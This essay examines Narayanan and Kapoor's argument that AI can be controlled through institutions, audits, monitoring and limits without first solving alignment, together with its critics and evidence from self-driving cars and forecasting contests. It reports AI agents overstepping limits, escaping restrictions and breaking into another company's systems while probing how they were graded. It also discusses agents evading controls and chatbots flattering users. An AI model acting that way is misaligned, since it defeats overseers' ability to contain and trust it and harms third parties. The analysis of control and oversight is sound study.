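# Controlling AI through institutions rather than alignment: Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and its critics

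## What it means to control AI without first solving alignment

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, where Narayanan is a professor and directs the Center for Information Technology Policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as deeply as electricity did, over decades rather than years. They argue that people can keep control of it through mostly familiar means, including audits, monitoring, safety engineering, regulation, liability law and institutions that can absorb a shock.

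### The view the essay opposes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the idea of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps one day superintelligent, meaning far more able than humans in nearly every field. They think superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. The Ezra Klein Show's podcast episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), with Narayanan as the guest, also starts by contrasting AI as an "alien mind" with AI as a technology similar enough to past ones that history is a guide to it.

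The best-known statement of the opposing view is AI 2027, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander. It came out two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say the timing was a coincidence, but readers have treated the two documents as a pair ever since and looked for a position between them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a position will be hard to find, because the two accounts start from different ideas of how a technology comes to affect a society. For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, their whole account will probably be wrong, not just parts of it.

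The word "normal" has misled many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small or even predictable. They have since written that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to signal their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to the history of technology.

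Narayanan and Kapoor mean the phrase "AI as normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The prescription makes the thesis hard to test. When they call AI a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", they are partly urging people to control it. If governments and companies neglected to do so and something went badly wrong, that would count against the prediction, but they could still say that control had been possible. They admit to some looseness here, and describe their aim as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

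### Alignment and control

Alignment here means making an AI system act as its developer or user intends. A misaligned system acts against that intent even though nobody involved wishes any harm. The essay gives the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, because the order left out most of what the person wanted. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user intends, as when a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email and gets one.

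Some writers use "alignment" to mean that an AI shares human values. Narayanan and Kapoor set that meaning aside, and they call the goal of guaranteeing it for a future superintelligence "fuzzy and unrealistic". They also use "model alignment" to mean the extra training by which developers get a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers do this routinely, and it works up to a point. But solving alignment would require a method that reliably makes a system act as intended however capable it becomes, and nobody has one. The question is whether people need such a method before they can safely live with advanced AI.

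Control is a broader term than alignment, covering any technical or institutional means by which people limit, check, stop or correct an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual discussion focuses on two extremes: a developer aligns the model and then leaves all safety decisions to it while it runs, or a person reviews and approves every action. They see only a very limited role for either. Reviewing everything loses most of the benefit of automation, so in practice the reviewer approves actions without really checking them, or the careful firm loses business to a less careful one. They place their hopes in the many arrangements in between, such as assessing a system before deployment, monitoring it while it runs and restricting what it can access.

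Narayanan and Kapoor treat alignment as one form of control among others. They argue that the other forms should be strong enough to hold when alignment fails, or when nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. "Control without alignment" is a slightly misleading phrase for this proposal, since they do not want companies to deploy unaligned models and then contain them.

### From capability to power to loss of control

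The dispute with the superintelligence view is about a causal chain. As AI systems become more capable, they may gain power, and if they gain enough power, people may lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They prefer the term to "intelligence", which they consider too poorly defined to measure on a single scale. They agree that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Anyone who wants to prevent loss of control can therefore intervene at two points, the step from capability to power or the step from power to loss of control.

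People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from acquiring dangerous power. They therefore think safety depends on alignment, which means making sure that a very powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own view as "precisely the opposite". They would let AI systems become more capable but keep them from acquiring dangerous power.

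One reason to think AI can be controlled without first solving alignment is that much of what an AI system can do in the world depends on things outside the system. A model that outperforms every clerk in a bank's payments department still can't move money until the bank gives it credentials, a spending limit and permission to act. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. But "should be" implies that these limits are partly a matter of choice, and an organisation in a hurry can remove them.

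An AI system might also take power that nobody has granted it, if it is good enough at breaking into computers or persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this worry rests on two premises. The first is that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who are themselves using AI. The essay says the control problem is "much more tractable" if that is correct. The second is that ordinary layers of defence, from financial controls to cybersecurity, would contain a misaligned system that tried to take power. Unless at least one of these premises holds, there is little reason to be confident that blocking the first step would work.

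Narayanan and Kapoor favour working on both steps at once up to a point, but they see a conflict between the two. For example, a model may have to decide whether a request for a persuasive email comes from a marketer or from someone running a phishing scam. The email is the same in both cases, so to judge well the model needs to know a lot about the user. That means giving it personal data, perhaps a search history, and more access generally, and access is a large part of power. Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety measures of this kind "increase the very risks they are intended to defend against". This is a fair objection to having models judge their users. It has much less force against alignment research that aims to keep a model from seeking power, since that research does not require giving the model users' personal data.

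### How strong the claim is

Narayanan and Kapoor's wording has shifted over nineteen months. In April 2025 they argued that staying in control does not require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs", though it could still take plenty of work. They predicted that new methods of control would keep appearing as advanced AI spread, and that a growing share of human jobs would consist of controlling AI.

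Five months later, in the September 2025 guide, they went further and wrote that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Confusingly, they also called their thesis "a very weak claim" in the same guide. There they meant the general causal picture, in which AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, far from the laboratory, so that there are many points at which somebody can intervene. A reader can accept that picture and still expect intervention to be very difficult. The judgement that control doesn't seem particularly hard is a separate and far stronger claim, and the guide has no new argument for it.

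In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment is "only one part". They want resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, to become central. They say existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reforms, and they do not repeat the claim that any of this looks easy.

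Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the role of alignment has changed only in emphasis. The 2025 essay already included the sentence "We are not against model alignment", and "one part of a portfolio" is a warmer description of the supporting role that alignment had there. They do seem to have changed their minds about difficulty. An omission from a launch announcement with a third author is weak evidence of this, but there is better evidence from two months earlier, when they responded to a series of incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Over the preceding months, agents had escaped their restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*,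 Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued that known methods would have prevented that break-in, but that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem". They now think people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in doing so, and they call themselves cautiously optimistic. An unsolved problem can still be easy, but people usually express cautious optimism, with conditions about investment and policy, about problems they consider hard.

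They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a system. The second admission affects their account of how AI risks arise, since the guide had placed those risks at deployment and "not when it is developed". The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, while trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

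Kapoor and Narayanan still expect additional investment in control to achieve more than additional investment in alignment. The remaining claim, and the one worth testing, is roughly that people can keep advanced AI in check without first solving alignment, provided they develop and adopt control measures outside the model. This claim is weaker than the September 2025 wording and considerably easier to defend.

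### The limits of the claim

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. This seriously limits their argument, because most arguments about catastrophe concern unlikely outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of a disastrous loss of control at one in ten can agree with them entirely about the median. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such numbers have no sound basis, because there is no useful set of past cases or precise model from which to derive them. They make the more modest claim that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk rather than a negligible one, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it.

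The essay explicitly excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics that need deeper analysis. This is a large exclusion, because armed forces have strong reasons to give machines power quickly and in secret, which the proposed controls are supposed to prevent. In their September 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list military AI among the specific risks that governments and companies should invest in defending against.

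The argument also covers a limited period. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, in which people and organisations remain in charge and much human work consists of supervising machines. They don't try to predict what comes after that. At the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to foresee electricity or computers would have been futile. The comparison works only if change is gradual enough for people to notice when they are nearing the end of the period they prepared for. Narayanan and Kapoor assume it will be, since they reject scenarios of a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives, meaning AI that improves the methods for building AI.

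Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on alignment as the main defence, not to alignment work itself. They credit this work with reducing harmful and biased outputs, making language models fit to sell, and making misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely independent of their more popular argument about the economy. In May 2026, they discussed the journalist Derek Thompson's views in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its name with their essay. Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly, citing average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that looked easy to automate. But he thinks the dangers of AI are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why these two positions are consistent. The economic argument rests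 on the slow spread of new technology through firms, which have to redesign their work around it. Attackers don't have to wait for that. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned system that acts on its own, so the slow adoption of AI in offices is poor evidence that people could contain such a system.

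## The proposed controls and the institutions that would run them

### Between trusting the model and approving every action

A model often knows too little to be left with safety decisions, as the example of the email that may be marketing or fraud showed. Requiring a person to approve every action also fails. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to pay the 200 small invoices it receives each day. A clerk who must approve every payment has a little over two minutes for each, so either the clerk checks them carefully and the hospital saves very little, or the clerk approves them without a meaningful review.

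The hypothetical hospital can show how the controls in between work. Suppose the agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to $5,000 per payment and $50,000 a day. It submits one batch of payments at nine every morning, weekends included. The bank holds each batch for 24 hours, during which staff can cancel any payment.

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
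| Approved payees only | Payment to a made-up company | A false bill from a supplier on the list |
| $5,000 per payment | A $900 bill paid as $90,000 | A large sum split into small payments |
| $50,000 a day | An eleventh payment of $5,000 | The same loss again the next day |
| 24-hour hold | Any false payment that staff spot in time | Any false payment that nobody checks |

Most of these ideas come from older fields. The approved list applies the computer security rule of least privilege. The agent gets only the access its task requires, so it can't add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details or open patients' records. The daily limit works as a circuit breaker, which halts operation automatically at a set threshold. Stock markets got new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The hold makes the agent's actions reversible.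 Bills above $5,000 and bills the agent is unsure about go to a person, which engineers call escalation.

The hospital would also want a fail-safe, such as having the agent pay nobody if the supplier list doesn't load. Stopping payments for an afternoon is safe, but after a month the oxygen supplier may stop delivering, so somebody has to notice that the fail-safe has tripped. Programmers could use formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, to show that the payment software never releases more than $50,000 a day, though the proof would not show that any of the invoices were genuine.

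Monitoring and auditing cover some of that gap. A monitor watches the agent as it runs and alerts staff when, say, a supplier's bills double. An auditor tests the agent on old and fake invoices before the hospital starts using it, then compares a sample of payments with actual deliveries every month. AI can do part of this work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests using language models to judge proposed actions and having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones.

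Audits can miss a lot, as the essay's own hospital example shows. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing to get much better at catching such errors, but they say this hasn't happened yet.

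### How much the hospital could lose

Suppose the agent submits $50,000 of false payments every morning. The limits cap the hospital's loss at $50,000 for each full 24-hour period between the first bad batch and the moment staff freeze the account. If staff freeze it within the first day, the hospital loses nothing, because the batch is still on hold. If the trouble starts at nine on Friday and nobody looks until ten on Monday, three batches have gone out and the loss is $150,000. If only a monthly audit would catch it, the loss could reach $1.5 million in 30 days.

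The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can't change its own limits, the supplier list or the hold, because the bank's software enforces them and the agent has no access to that software.
- It has no other route to the money, such as a second account or a clerk whom it can persuade to add a supplier.
- The daily limit covers all the hospital's agents together. Ten agents with separate limits could lose $500,000 a day.
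- Staff who have the authority to cancel payments check every batch, and can tell a false invoice from a real one.

An agent that merely makes mistakes is unlikely to find another route to the money. An agent that is working against its limits may look for a way around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Money is also an easy case, since people can count it and sometimes get it back. A $5,000 limit has no obvious equivalent for an agent that advises doctors on treatment.

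### What would make firms use the controls

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason firms control AI, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". This is plausible for the hospital, which would lose its own money. It is much less plausible when the harm falls on somebody else, as they acknowledge. They cite American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories, where firms competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them responsible for the consequences.

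Regulators have several ways to do that. They can set standards and inspect firms, require labels or certificates that tell buyers what they can't judge for themselves, or take away a firm's licence. Courts can hold firms liable for the harm they cause, though Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may be hard to prove what caused a harm and that the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful development. They also concede that these measures offer little protection if a company is big enough to cause a catastrophe before the market or the courts can punish it.

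Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best case. In 2025 they compared four companies and concluded that safety had helped to cause commercial success. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had expanded cautiously and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise had expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to shut down. Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, but the link is clear for Cruise, which fell behind largely because it lost its licence.

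On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars of Waymo, Narayanan and Kapoor's model of caution, from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that the ban stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

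This is fairly close to the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. When the driving software kept failing on one kind of road, a regulator barred the cars from those roads, and they kept driving elsewhere. Nobody had to prove that the software would always behave as intended.

The record on repairs is less encouraging. Federal investigators are also looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo released a software update to fix the problem in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place.

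Tesla's recent history fits the market argument less well, because an aggressive approach has so far not kept the company out of the market. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had itself certified that the cars met federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an audit of that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The allegation is unproven.

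Tesla's court cases illustrate both reservations about liability. In 2019 a driver using its Autopilot system bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran through a junction and killed a young woman. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% at fault and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the award. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage socially useful innovation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

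Liability also produces less public information than one might hope. Tesla usually settles fatal cases shortly before they reach a jury (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). It did so again in September 2026, in a case about a car that hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). The terms are confidential. Carmakers report crashes to the federal regulator, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those reports (Hill and Parkinson, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

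Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media has gone much worse. Critics blame its recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI that chooses what people see, for many social ills. Competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on these algorithms more heavily, market forces did not align revenue with social benefit, and regulators were slow to act. One reason for the difference is that a car crash usually has an identifiable cause and damages the company's reputation at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Another is that societies have had over a century to develop safety standards for transport. In the car's early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

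Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An agent that pays invoices is like transport, because every payment leaves a record and the victim of a wrong payment can count the loss. A chatbot that slowly changes what millions of people believe is closer to social media, and for such systems the essay mostly proposes early evidence-gathering and transparency.

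### Resilience against nonproliferation

Controls on one AI system don't help when an attacker runs another system without them. The usual answer is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They would strengthen the potential targets and leave control with the people closest to each use. A hospital, for example, would set the limits on its AI agent rather than depend on the AI company's judgement.

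In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson called Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He has in mind extraordinary government action, which could include stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

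Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that nonproliferation would delay the spread of AI only briefly and require more and more restrictions. Nuclear controls worked to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, the basic methods are public, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep AI from spreading, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the publication of research. Resilience has a decent record by comparison. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, nobody restricted access to the internet. Software companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous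 materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed.

The proposal's weak point is its reliance on government. Resilience needs legislation, money, early-warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan write that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such tasks. They call its record on resilience underwhelming. This is a serious admission, because resilience, their alternative to nonproliferation, requires more from government than nonproliferation does, and from more parts of it. They respond that governments should get better at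 ordinary policymaking, which is sensible advice but gives little reason to expect governments to improve in time.

Some resilience policies could also backfire. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition between developers, but acknowledge that both might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course, which would be difficult with open models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

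### What both camps want, and what the law requires

People who expect superintelligence support many of the same controls. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote AI 2027. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that developers need control mechanisms that work even if alignment stays unsolved. They opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate the most advanced systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. But the AI 2027 writers still consider alignment essential because they expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

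Agreement has produced little federal law in the United States. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan said they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A 2024 EU directive also treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from defects without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In the United States, liability still comes mostly from ordinary state law.

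A duty to evaluate or report is weaker than the power California used against Waymo. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control, meaning that a system can be stopped, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the authority, information, independence and time to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators of AI companies "can look and warn, but not stop". The EU act is a partial exception, since it allows the European Commission to have a model withdrawn from the European market. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count a power to stop as real only if someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. By that standard, regulation of self-driving cars is well ahead of regulation of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

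### Whether institutions will still need people

All these controls assume that institutions will continue to serve the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions do so partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This dependence is weaker in oil states, where the government needs less tax revenue from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think that if AI did most of the work, elections and courts might survive but lose the pressure that makes them effective. This could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, so the objection also applies to people who rely on alignment.

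Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer when they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this with industrialisation, when machines took over manual tasks and factory work shifted towards monitoring and directing them. If they are right, firms and governments will still need large numbers of people, who will still earn wages, pay taxes and be able to refuse. They take slower social damage seriously, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, and consider it more important than AI takeover if AI is a normal technology, but they think it unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

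The two sides disagree about whether competition will keep people in control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that don't. Both could be right at different times. While AI is unreliable, supervision saves firms more money than it costs, but those savings shrink as AI becomes more reliable. Once supervision costs more than it saves, people would stay in control only where the law required it, and the law would depend on governments whose motives Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

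Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also assumes uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence, a weakness that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in such accounts. Workers losing their income would still have votes for much of that time, and could use them to slow that progress. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to sway both policy and public opinion.

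The prediction about jobs also gives little indication of how many there will be. The controls in the invoice example are useful because they need little human attention. If a hospital replaces ten clerks with an agent and keeps one of them to supervise it, a person is still in control, but the other nine have lost whatever bargaining power their jobs gave them.

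## Whether AI could become more powerful than people who use AI

### The fair comparison

Human supervisors are of little use if the AI they supervise can outmanoeuvre them. Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that this won't happen, because the supervisors will have AI too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's premise is about power rather than intelligence. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but unlike them have the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so better AI also makes its users more powerful. The fair way to judge who will end up in control is therefore to compare an AI acting alone with people who also have AI, rather than with an unaided person.

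Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that depend on speed. In chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. They think few real-world tasks are like this. When a task does depend on speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole system.

A person with an AI can do at least as well as the AI alone, if only by copying its answers, but only while the AI does what the person wants. An AI assistant makes a clerk better at catching false invoices if it reports honestly, but worse if it covers for the agent that submitted them. The comparison therefore assumes that people have some AI they can trust, which is part of what alignment is supposed to provide. People could rely on simpler systems that they have tested thoroughly, but they would then be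 using a weaker AI to compete with the most capable one, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not shown that they would keep up.

### Whether superintelligence makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people acting with its help. Scott Alexander responded in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that intelligence is poorly defined, and Alexander replies that size is too. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on the measure, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both. Similarly, he argues, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

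Alexander is right that a quality can be vague at the margin and obvious at the extremes, so "superintelligence" is not a meaningless word. But his comparison of a tree shrew with Mozart does not address whether AI could become more powerful than people who use AI, because the tree shrew could not use Mozart's abilities.

The two sides also disagree about the limit on how well any person or AI could perform. Many tasks have what Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error, meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because events are partly random. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave the example of predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, which chaos theory rules out for any mind. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in a surprising number of tasks.

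Alexander accepts that limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, and later teams with better software improved on them. Evolution never selected humans for forecasting accuracy, so it would be odd if they had reached the maximum.

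In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander assumes the biological view of ability that they reject. They never thought the limit was fixed, since better polling and training improve forecasts, and advances in AI can help human forecasters too. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can reach nearly all the achievable accuracy.

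This answers the historical part of Alexander's argument, because the improvements since 1980 came from selection, training and tools rather than biology. But it doesn't show that a person will always add something to what an AI can do alone. In chess, the human contribution has shrunk to almost nothing, and only evidence about particular tasks can show where else that will happen.

### The forecasting prediction

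One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two testable predictions is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the closest thing to a direct contest. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus then compared the professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for the whole series. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

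| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The contest also covers much besides geopolitics. Metaculus's examples of typical spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

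A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI systems.

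Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although a randomised trial had found that teams do better. The lack of teamwork matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. Good Judgment also objects that few of the questions resemble the geopolitical ones decision-makers ask; one, for example, was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

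The ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, have a further problem. Forecasters can see the market's current price, so a system can do well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, checked the forecasters with enough settled market questions and found that 442 did worse than the price they had been shown. None of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it.

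The Metaculus Cup, an open competition, has more geopolitical content, including questions about elections in Nepal and an American attack on Iran (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). People took the top two places in the spring cup, and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, by 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose system came third in the spring, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville still likens the cups to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

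De Neufville attributes the change to AI's speed. AI can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, while people have to use judgement in place of analysis they have no time for. If that is right, speed matters a good deal in forecasting, and the chess exception is wider than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. People can also use AI for the research, as top forecasters already do, but de Neufville now asks how much human supervision the AI still needs.

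Testing the prediction as worded would require trained teams, free to discuss and revise their forecasts, to compete with current AI on geopolitical questions, and none of these contests did that. The results so far mostly show people and AI performing equally well, which the prediction allows. This could mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that AI is on its way to surpassing people. The bots went from 20 points behind to level in about a year. Several more seasons of level scores would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, while a clear lead for the bots would count heavily against them. They never said how large a lead would be "meaningful", and they concede that the prediction is hard to make precise.

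Even if AI clearly beat people on such questions, planning would require much more. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but he treats conditional forecasts as an open problem. One such forecast is how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone choosing between actions, whether a government or an AI system seeking power, needs conditional forecasts.

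### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Ordinary persuasion experiments cannot settle this, because the participants have too little at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate to charity without an AI persuading them.

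A proper test would compare AI with skilled human persuaders, such as experienced fraudsters, in getting people to do something that harmed them. Researchers could hardly run that experiment ethically, so much of the evidence will have to come from real-world events. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. That is mildly reassuring, though changing somebody's vote is not the same as getting them to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers. They link this harm to chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which can hurt some people even when nobody has trained the chatbots to manipulate them.

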